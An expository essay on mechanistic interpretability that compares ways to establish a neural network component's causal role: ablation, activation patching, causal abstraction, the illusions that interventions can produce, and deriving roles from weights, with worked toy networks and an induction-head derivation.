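# Establishing the causal role of a neural network's parts without ablation or intervention

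## What counts as the causal role of a part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of very many simple operations. Engineers choose how the operations are laid out, but training on data sets the numbers inside them, and the people who build a network mostly do not know how it computes its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the work to taking apart an engine. Researchers break the network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposal. A description of a component's role can cover what makes it active, what follows once it is active, or preferably both.

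Researchers usually test a component's causal role by interfering with the component and watching the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that interpretability researchers who call a method "causal" generally mean that it works this way. Whether interference is the only way to learn a component's causal role depends on what "causal role" means, and researchers use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

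### The parts of a network

A network's weights are numbers that are learned in training and stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output, so they change with the input. A neuron, the smallest unit that produces an activation, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

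Most large language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. If zₗ is the stream after layer l, then

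zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the layer's two halves. The attention half consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head carries information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. The other half, the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), is a block of neurons that processes each token's stream separately. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into one score for every possible next token. These scores are the logits, and a token with a higher logit is a more probable continuation.

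The residual stream is a plain sum, so every head's output remains a separate term in the total. For the same reason, multiplying the output weights of an early component by the input weights of a later one gives the strength of the linear connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight.

Heads and neurons need not match anything a person would recognise, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern across many neurons). The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively prefers one. It shows that small networks trained on synthetic data can store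 more features than they have dimensions, for instance five features in two dimensions, provided that each feature is rarely present. This is called superposition. Because the directions cannot all be at right angles, when one feature is active, others also register faintly, an effect called interference.

A "component" is any part of a network that someone claims has a role, such as a single weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a feature or a learned piece of the weights.

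### Ablation and activation patching

An intervention sets a component to a value it would not have taken on the given input, then lets the rest of the computation run. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the one it had on a chosen second input.

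Mueller's illustration of patching uses the agreement of subject and verb. A researcher runs the model on "The managers" and stores the activation of one component, say an attention head. She then runs it on "The manager" and records how strongly the logits favour "is" over "are". Finally she runs "The manager" again with the stored activation in place of the head's own. If the preference for "is" shrinks, the head's activation made a difference to it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general formula. For an output measure m, an input x and a component z with ordinary value z₁ and substituted value z₂,

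effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that the network computed for itself.

Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph". A network's operations form a complete diagram of what influences what. There are no hidden variables, and in a deterministic network an experimenter can repeat a run with only one number changed. A biologist studying a brain has neither advantage. Because the diagram is complete, whatever an experiment could reveal must already follow from the weights and the input, which gives hope of establishing causal roles without intervention.

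### Removal effect, direct contribution, selected function

One natural way to describe what an attention head did for a model's answer is to say how the answer changes when the head is removed. This change, called the head's removal effect, includes the effects of later components responding to the loss. It also depends on the input, so researchers usually average it over an input distribution (a range of inputs and their frequencies).

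Another reply is to give the head's direct contribution to the output. In a transformer, let v be the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and let d be the difference between the unembedding vectors of two candidate next tokens. The dot product v · d is the amount the head adds to the difference between the two candidates' scores. Calculating it takes only the model's weights and the activations from the ordinary run. (A head can also contribute directly to a later component, and the calculation then uses that component's input weights in place of d.) Transformers rescale the stream just before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so McGrath and colleagues hold this factor at the value it had in the run. The contributions of all the layers and the original token's embedding then add up to the logits.

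Many papers describe a component's direct contribution as the effect of an intervention. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that help a model continue ordered sequences, measures a head's direct effect by subtracting its output at the end of the model and adding an ablated output in its place, so that no later component can react. When the ablated output is zero and the rescaling factor stays fixed, this effect is just the head's direct contribution. Direct contributions may not predict the effect of an ordinary ablation, in which later components can react. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by dot products of this kind but does not assume that they add up to the true effect of an intervention, because the rescaling and the interactions among later components can be nonlinear.

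One can also answer by saying what the head is for. On one notion of function in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why natural selection kept hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this isn't their function because it doesn't explain why selection kept them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on this tradition to explain how AI systems could have meaningful states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies it to weights, so that a configuration of weights gets its function from its part in lowering the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A component's selected function is the effect for which training built or kept it. Because this function depends on the component's history, the component can have it even when it is doing nothing, just as a spare tyre has a function while it sits in the boot.

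### What fixes a causal fact and how anyone comes to know it

Researchers can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about what makes it true that a component caused an output. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C when E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. This account treats causation as dependence, which is determined by facts about what would have happened. A rival account treats causation as production, in which a cause brings about its effect through a connected process. In a network, that process is the chain of computation that actually ran, so what would have happened in another run is irrelevant.

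Neither view commits a researcher to a particular method. Someone who thinks causal facts are facts about dependence can sometimes learn them without ablation, by calculating from the weights what the output would have been if a part had been changed. Someone who thinks causes are producers can still use ablation as evidence, much as a plumber closes a valve to learn which pipe was carrying the water. The claim that one can establish a causal role without intervention can therefore mean two things. The modest reading is that the role consists in what would happen under intervention, but researchers can learn this another way. The ambitious reading is that the role consists in something other than what would happen under intervention.

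The modest reading is closer to current practice than it may sound. When researchers ablate part of a network, they run another calculation with the same weights and overwrite a number in it. Deriving the result on paper differs mainly in that a proof covers all inputs instead of one, and that nobody can do the algebra by hand for billions of weights.

Some gaps between evidence and conclusion also remain under any definition of causal role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two. Information that a researcher can decode from a component's activations may play no part in producing the behaviour. An ablation can establish that a component matters to the behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does.

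### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to pull these ideas apart. It has one input x, two neurons A and B, and one output y:

A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(x − 2A)

y = A + B

When x is zero or negative, A is 0, and B is ReLU(x), which is also 0. When x is positive, A equals x, and the sum going into B is x − 2x = −x, which is negative, so B is again 0. B is therefore 0 for every input, and y is ReLU(x). Here is what happens at x = 1 under each way of setting the neurons to zero.

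| Intervention | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary run, A's direct contribution is 1 and B's is 0, so A produces the whole output. Yet A's removal effect is 0, because A was holding B at zero, and once A is removed, B switches on and supplies the missing 1. B's removal effect is also 0, because B was already inactive. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore gives the same score to the neuron that produces the entire output and the neuron that contributes nothing in the ordinary run.

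A and B both feed into y with weight 1, so judging importance by the size of the output weight would rank them equally. The full set of weights does contain the answer, as the algebra above shows, but finding it required following the connection from A to B and checking every input. Derivatives at x = 1 agree with the direct contribution. A small change in A changes y by the same amount, because B stays off until A falls below 0.5.

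The removal effect itself depends on which value replaces A. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that A's average value is 0.5. If we ablate A at x = 1 by setting it to that average, B becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and y falls from 1 to 0.5. The removal effect of A is then 0.5, whereas it was 0 when we set A to zero.

The three equations don't determine B's selected function, because training histories that give B different functions could produce exactly the same weights. If the network was trained with dropout, a common technique that switches neurons off at random, B would have lowered the loss whenever A was off, and its function could be to stand in for A. If the network was trained with no neurons switched off, B might be left over from some earlier stage of training and have no function. B is now off on every input, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its weights is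 zero, and ordinary training on that loss would not change them.

The removal effect of 0 and the direct contribution of 1 are both correct, because y did not depend on A but A did produce y. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. In their stock case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies the case to attention heads and recovers the effect of the preempting head by holding the backup at the value it had in the ordinary run. Here that means holding B at 0, so removing A takes y from 1 to 0. This looks like the right result for A. But both neurons are at zero in that run, which is the last row of the table, so someone else could read the result as showing only that the network needs at least one of the two. To attribute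 the change to A instead, one needs a reason to keep B off. The natural reason is that B was off in the ordinary run, a fact that did not come from an intervention.

In trained language models, later components usually compensate for only part of the effect of removing an earlier one. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found that measuring a layer's importance by ablation and by its direct contribution to the output gives different results in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

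The question is whether a researcher can establish a component's causal role without intervening, using only the weights, ordinary activations and training history, and what she loses if she tries. Interventionists hold that a causal claim must be tested by intervening. Others would read the role from the weights, estimate it from activations and derivatives, or base it on what training selected the component to do. Some philosophers hold that causal structure belongs to the process or system itself, and that an intervention could at best reveal it. These groups disagree about backups like B, about large weights that do nothing useful, and about whether any evidence can single out one causal account.

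## The case for intervention

Interventionists hold that a component's causal role is what would change if someone changed the component. The best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give Woodward's definition: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. This definition separates causes from signs. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm and not a cause, because pushing the needle down does not bring a storm.

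The intervention has to be possible, but nobody has to carry it out. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. A neural network's weights and architecture supply all the functions, so a calculation from the weights can establish an interventionist causal claim as well as an experiment can. Interventionism is a view about what causal statements mean, and it excludes causal claims that have no consequences for any intervention.

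This definition can count a neuron as a cause even if the neuron is never active. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, where A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A) and y = A + B, neuron B is 0 on every input. B is still a direct cause of y, because raising B from 0 to 1 while A stays at 1 would raise y from 1 to 2. This shows that a connection exists, but not that the network ever uses it. An interventionist who wants to describe what the network normally does has to say which interventions count, and most of the method's problems come from that choice.

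### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this hierarchy in *Position* to a model that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, a researcher finds that some activations predict whether the model will refuse. At the level of intervention, she sets those activations to a chosen value and finds that refusals become more or less common over a set of prompts. At the counterfactual level, she takes one harmful prompt that the model complied with and asks which change to its activations would have made it refuse. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one, but Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers often use it that way.

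Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific activation, since a researcher can repeat a deterministic run with one number changed. Their own example allows this kind of conclusion about a single run. Their concern does hold for claims about concepts. To find out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless, a researcher must first know which activations represent harmlessness and nothing else.

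### Why decoding does not show use

Before interventions became common, researchers relied heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses the word. They take from the philosophical literature three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. An ordinary probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

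A network with three hidden units makes the gap exact. It comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe can read x perfectly from h₁. But h₁ has an output weight of zero, so changing it cannot affect y. x affects y only through h₃, from which a probe can read x just as well.

Interventionists often use this argument to support experiments, but it shows only that activations alone are not enough, not that experiments are necessary. In this network, the zero weight proves that h₁ has no effect, and anyone can see that weight without changing any activations.

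### What to put in a component's place

To ablate a component a researcher must put some value in its place, and the choice affects the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the component's value on a randomly drawn input) with their own proposal, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage. If M(x) is the network's ordinary output and M(x, a) its output with the component set to a, the constant is

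a* = the a that minimises the average of Loss(M(x, a), M(x))

Researchers find it by gradient descent. None of these four replacements carries information about the current input, so each removes all the information the component would have passed to the rest of the network.

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later components needed, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A later component may respond as if the network had received a different input, or it may receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance. Optimal ablation uses the constant replacement that gives the lowest loss. Its loss is never higher than under the other three methods, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of losses from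 constants. Any further loss under another method must therefore come from spoofing.

To calculate the effect for neuron A of the two-neuron network, let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the squared difference from the ordinary output.

| Replacement for A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.083 |
| Value from a random other input | 0.104 |
| Best constant (here 0) | 0 |

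With A set to 0.5, B stays off and y is 0.5 whatever the input. With A set to 0, B takes over and the output is perfect. Optimal ablation therefore assigns A no importance, although A produces the whole output in the ordinary run. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the network could have done without the component, but it doesn't show what the component did.

The choice of ablation method greatly affects results in a real model. Li and Janson tested the language model GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the menu to" with "Anna". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, most of what the older methods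 measured for the median component was spoofing.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement from a closely matched input. A researcher picks a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in the one respect she wants to study. She can then patch in either direction. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour can do without the component's normal value. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, reports denoising results with a common formula, where m is a measure of the output such as a difference between two logits:

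fraction recovered = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean output.

In the two-neuron network from earlier, the clean input x = 1 gives an output of 1, and the corrupted input x = 0 gives an output of 0.

| Patch | A | B | y | Fraction of the clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise A (A = 1 in the run on x = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
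| Denoise B (B = 0 in the run on x = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise A (A = 0 in the run on x = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise B (B = 0 in the run on x = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising, like zero ablation, gives the same result for both neurons. Denoising distinguishes them, because restoring A's clean value is enough to produce the clean output and restoring B's is not. Intervention can therefore explain this network better than single ablations suggested. A is sufficient for the output on these inputs but not necessary, because B is a backup.

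Researchers can also patch everything except the component. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on choosing between candidate circuits in a toy network, found several candidates with perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. One set of neurons scored higher than the others only when the experiments patched the rest of the network, and even then different sets of connections among those neurons scored the same.

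Path patching is more selective than ordinary ablation because it changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves the rest of its influence alone. Suppose that x = 1 and only y receives a 0 in place of A's value. B still receives A = 1 and stays off, so y falls from 1 to 0. If instead only B receives the 0, B switches on and y rises from 1 to 2. A therefore has an effect of 1 along the direct path and an effect of −1 along the path through B. An ordinary ablation measures the sum of these effects, which is zero. The effect along the direct path is A's direct contribution. At least in a case like this, then, the removal effect and the direct contribution correspond to two different interventions, and an interventionist can account for both.

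### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The interventions described so far measure how much a component matters, but researchers usually also want to know what it computes. Geiger and colleagues approach this by comparing the network with a simpler causal model that represents a hypothesis about the computation. In their example, a task with four binary inputs, the hypothesis is that the network first checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal (P), then whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal (Q), and answers "yes" if P and Q match.

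The first hidden layer of their network contains four neurons:

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

H₁ and H₂ are both zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so the pair should correspond to P. H₃ and H₄ should correspond to Q. The remaining layers compare the pairs and output zero, which counts as "yes", when both pairs show a match or both show a mismatch.

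An interchange intervention tests the correspondence by giving some neurons the values they have on another input. The base input is (1, 0, 1, 1). Its first pair differs and its second pair matches, so H = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is "no". The source input is (0, 0, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second differs, so H = (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is again "no". Copying H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run gives H = (0, 0, 0, 0), and the answer becomes "yes". The hypothesis predicts this, since P is now true and Q already was. The test is fairly demanding because neither input produces a "yes" on its own.

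The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way under every relevant intervention. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the simpler model, and let ω translate interventions. The requirement is

τ(result of intervention i on the network) = result of intervention ω(i) on the simpler model

for every i in the chosen set. In large models researchers sample pairs of inputs and report how often the two agree, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy. The relevant variable may not line up with individual neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space whose interchange produces the predicted outputs. High accuracy does not show that the hypothesis is the only one that fits.

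This is the strongest form of the interventionist method because the hypothesis must predict the results in many situations that the researcher did not use to construct it. For a network this small, though, the neuron definitions and weights are enough to prove the agreement for all sixteen inputs, and the experiment becomes valuable when researchers can't produce such a proof.

### States the network never reaches

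The main objection to intervention within the field is that it can put the network into a state that no input would produce. The resulting behavior may then not reflect how the network normally works.

Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network shows how badly this can mislead. Patching along a direction v replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v. If p is the projection of an activation on v, the patched activation is

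h_patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base)·v

Let v point equally along h₁, which has no effect on the output, and h₂, which is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3. We would expect this result if v carried the value of x to the output, but in the ordinary network it doesn't. The patch changes h₂ because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and h₂ is connected to the output even though it never varies on its own.

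Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction in that MLP meant to carry information about the order of the two names. Patching the whole MLP increased the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, while patching only the learned direction reduced it by 46.7%. To diagnose this suspicious intervention result, they used the MLP's output weights. They removed the part of the direction that those weights map to zero, which could have no effect of its own, and the reduction fell to 13.5%.

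Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues point out that the hidden layer of the three-unit network can be rotated so that the illusory direction becomes the faithful one. They base their case for the illusion in GPT-2 on the fact that no such rotation is available within a single component.

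Later work suggests that the problem is general. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost state with the second coordinate of the topmost state gives a state r√2 from the centre. This state is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. They also examined three common methods, including a version of DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that all three produced states that departed from the natural distribution.

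Such a departure can be harmless, for instance when it lies in a direction that later layers don't respond to. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their worked example, a layer of three ReLU units separates class A from class B, and the third unit is off for every natural state of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state makes the network output "A", as intended, but for one of the two class-B states the third unit alone produces that output. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the network recognises class A.

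An objective that rewards large effects makes the problem worse. In published results, patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows when this happens. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the source input changes the state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit the state moves along either coordinate. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this patch also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input never changed. Patching the perpendicular direction as well would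 cancel that movement and lower the output by 0.207, back to 1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last state before the output in fourteen models. They found that DAS trained in the usual way produced far larger effects than replacing the entire input. In one small model judging a movie review, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed at the true effect. Their argument also applies to a positive result in Makelov and colleagues' paper, which treats a direction in the residual stream as faithful. That direction scored 140.7%, while the full residual stream scored 123.6%. The direction may well carry the information, but the size of its score is not additional evidence that it does.

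### Keeping interventions natural

One reply is to use only values that the network produces, as resample ablation and interchange interventions do. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by resampling every activation that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describe this as a way to stay within the natural distribution, whereas Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that leave it on purpose. Both descriptions can seem right because, as the disc example shows, resampling guarantees that each value is natural but not that the combination is. Optimal ablation has a similar limit, because although it reduces spoofing as far as a constant can, its best constant may still be a value the component never takes.

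Researchers can also check afterwards how unusual the patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, compares each patched activation with the mean and spread of natural ones and flags outliers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched states in a Gemma 3 model pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and had 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. The paper concludes that this rules out generic effects of unnatural states.

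Liu and Chen tested whether an intervention's distance from a model's natural states shows if its success is misleading, and found it unreliable. They added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off showed exactly which interventions had depended on them. Across 1,405,500 interventions, they scored how well each distance measure identified the successes that had gone through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the successes that relied on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. A third measure, the kind that *reward-lens* uses, did better in some cases but was inconsistent.

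In a better test, Liu and Chen forced every later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. DAS was especially prone to finding the planted pathways. When these were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways.

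Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong with an intervention, but they don't measure how often it does. In the same four models without any additions, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, and that none of the patches of a full activation did. But when they used a restricted form of DAS, barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The low figures are reassuring only about failures that depend on neurons leaving their natural range, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

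Nothing here refutes interventionism as an account of meaning. A patch through a hidden pathway still correctly shows that the output would have changed if the network had been in that state, but it shouldn't be read as a claim about states the network does reach. The risk of this misreading is fairly low for full patches between matched inputs and much higher for directions that an optimiser chose for their effect. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a textbook, therefore relies on a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effects hold on new examples.

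But restricting the method to natural states makes it depend on observation, because researchers have to record ordinary activations to know which states are natural. In the two-neuron network, B is 0 on every input, so they would learn nothing about B by patching it with its natural value. Setting A to 0 when x = 1 switches B on, but A is naturally 0 only on other inputs. To learn that B can replace A, researchers must either put the network in a state it never reaches on its own or work out from the weights what would happen.

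## The case for reading causal roles from the weights

A network's weights and architecture specify every function in its causal model, so they determine the result of any intervention on one or more components. If G is all the computation that follows a component, setting that component to a value a on input x gives the output G(x, a), and G consists entirely of weights and fixed operations.

This argument is sound, but computing G(x, a) for one x and one a is no different from running the ablation. Reading roles from the weights requires a calculation that covers many inputs at once and takes less work than running the model on each of them. The two-neuron network allows this because two cases, x > 0 and x ≤ 0, cover every input. But each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with n of them may require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. In practice, weights can replace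 experiments only if trained networks have enough structure to keep the number of cases small.

The weights also leave out the input distribution, so on their own they do not settle a head's average removal effect on English text.

### Expanding a transformer into paths

Elhage and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, ignoring biases and the rescaling of the residual stream. Most of what remains is matrix multiplication, and a researcher can multiply matrices before seeing any input.

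The virtual weights introduced earlier are the simplest case. If an early layer with activations h adds W_out h to the stream, and a later layer multiplies the stream by W_in, then the later layer's input contains the term W_in(W_out h) = (W_in W_out)h, where W_in W_out is the matrix of virtual weights.

An attention head has four weight matrices, which combine into two. The query and key matrices combine into W_QK, which determines how much attention the head pays to each earlier token. The output and value matrices combine into W_OV, which determines what the head adds to the stream for a token that it attends to. If xᵢ is the stream at position i, then

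score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

head output at i = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

Softmax turns the scores into the attention A(i, j). It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the attention from each position adds up to 1.

In a one-layer model, the stream that enters the heads is just the embedding of each token, E tⱼ, where tⱼ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token. (Position information is left out here.) With U for the unembedding and h now numbering the heads, substitution gives

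logits at i = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) (U W_OV,h E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from a token to the logits. The first term skips the heads, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term passes through one head. That head's behaviour depends on two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, Eᵀ W_QK E, gives the attention score between any two tokens. The OV circuit, U W_OV E, gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

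These tables can reveal mistakes before anyone sees the model make them. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit must give high scores for attending to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must make "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

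The tables are exact, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one 2.5 billion entries, so researchers have to summarise them, and a summary can mislead. To detect heads that copy tokens, Elhage and colleagues checked whether the eigenvalues of the OV circuit were positive, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. But they warn that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet it lowers the first token's own logit by 1.

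### Deriving an induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a first-layer head added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that small models use this mainly for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "red fox ran red", an induction head attends to "fox", because "fox" followed "red" earlier, and raises the logit for "fox". A head that compares only the tokens themselves cannot do this, because the embedding of "fox" doesn't record that "red" came before it.

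Suppose that head 1, in the first layer, always pays all its attention to the previous token. After that layer, the stream at position j is

xⱼ = E tⱼ + W_OV,1 E tⱼ₋₁

Substituting this into the score formula for head 2, in the second layer, produces several terms. One of them compares the current token with the token before position j:

tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ W_QK,2 W_OV,1 E) tⱼ₋₁

If the matrix in brackets has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, head 2 attends to positions whose previous token matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because head 1 changes the keys that head 2 compares with its query. If the OV circuit of head 2 also copies tokens, the two heads together perform induction.

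Suppose the diagonal entries are 5 and all other terms in the score are 0. The model places a start marker before the text, and each token's logit equals head 2's total attention to that token. Head 2 then works as follows at the second "red".

| Position | Token | Previous token, supplied by head 1 | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | red | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
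| 2 | fox | red | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | ran | fox | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | red | ran | 0 | 0.007 |

The logit of "fox" is 0.974 and that of "red" is 0.013. The same algebra gives the effect of removing head 1. Every attention score in head 2 would be 0, so each of the five positions would receive attention of 0.2. "Red" occurs twice and would get 0.4, while "fox" would get 0.2, so the prediction would change from "fox" to "red". Head 1 contributes nothing directly to the logits, since its whole effect goes through head 2.

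The derivation also covers texts that nobody has tested. In any text of n positions where the current token has occurred exactly once before, the token that followed it receives attention of e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1). This falls to 0.13 when n is 1,000, so the head would be much weaker in long texts, and a test on short sentences would not show this.

### What still required running the model

Elhage and colleagues had the full formulas for their two-layer model, but they still ran it several times. They began with the weights, using a composition score to find out which heads might interact:

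composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices through which one head writes to the residual stream and another reads from it. To learn what the interacting heads did, the researchers looked at attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. They then tested the induction hypothesis on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They returned to the weights only after these tests, and found that the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices were strongly positive, as the hypothesis predicted.

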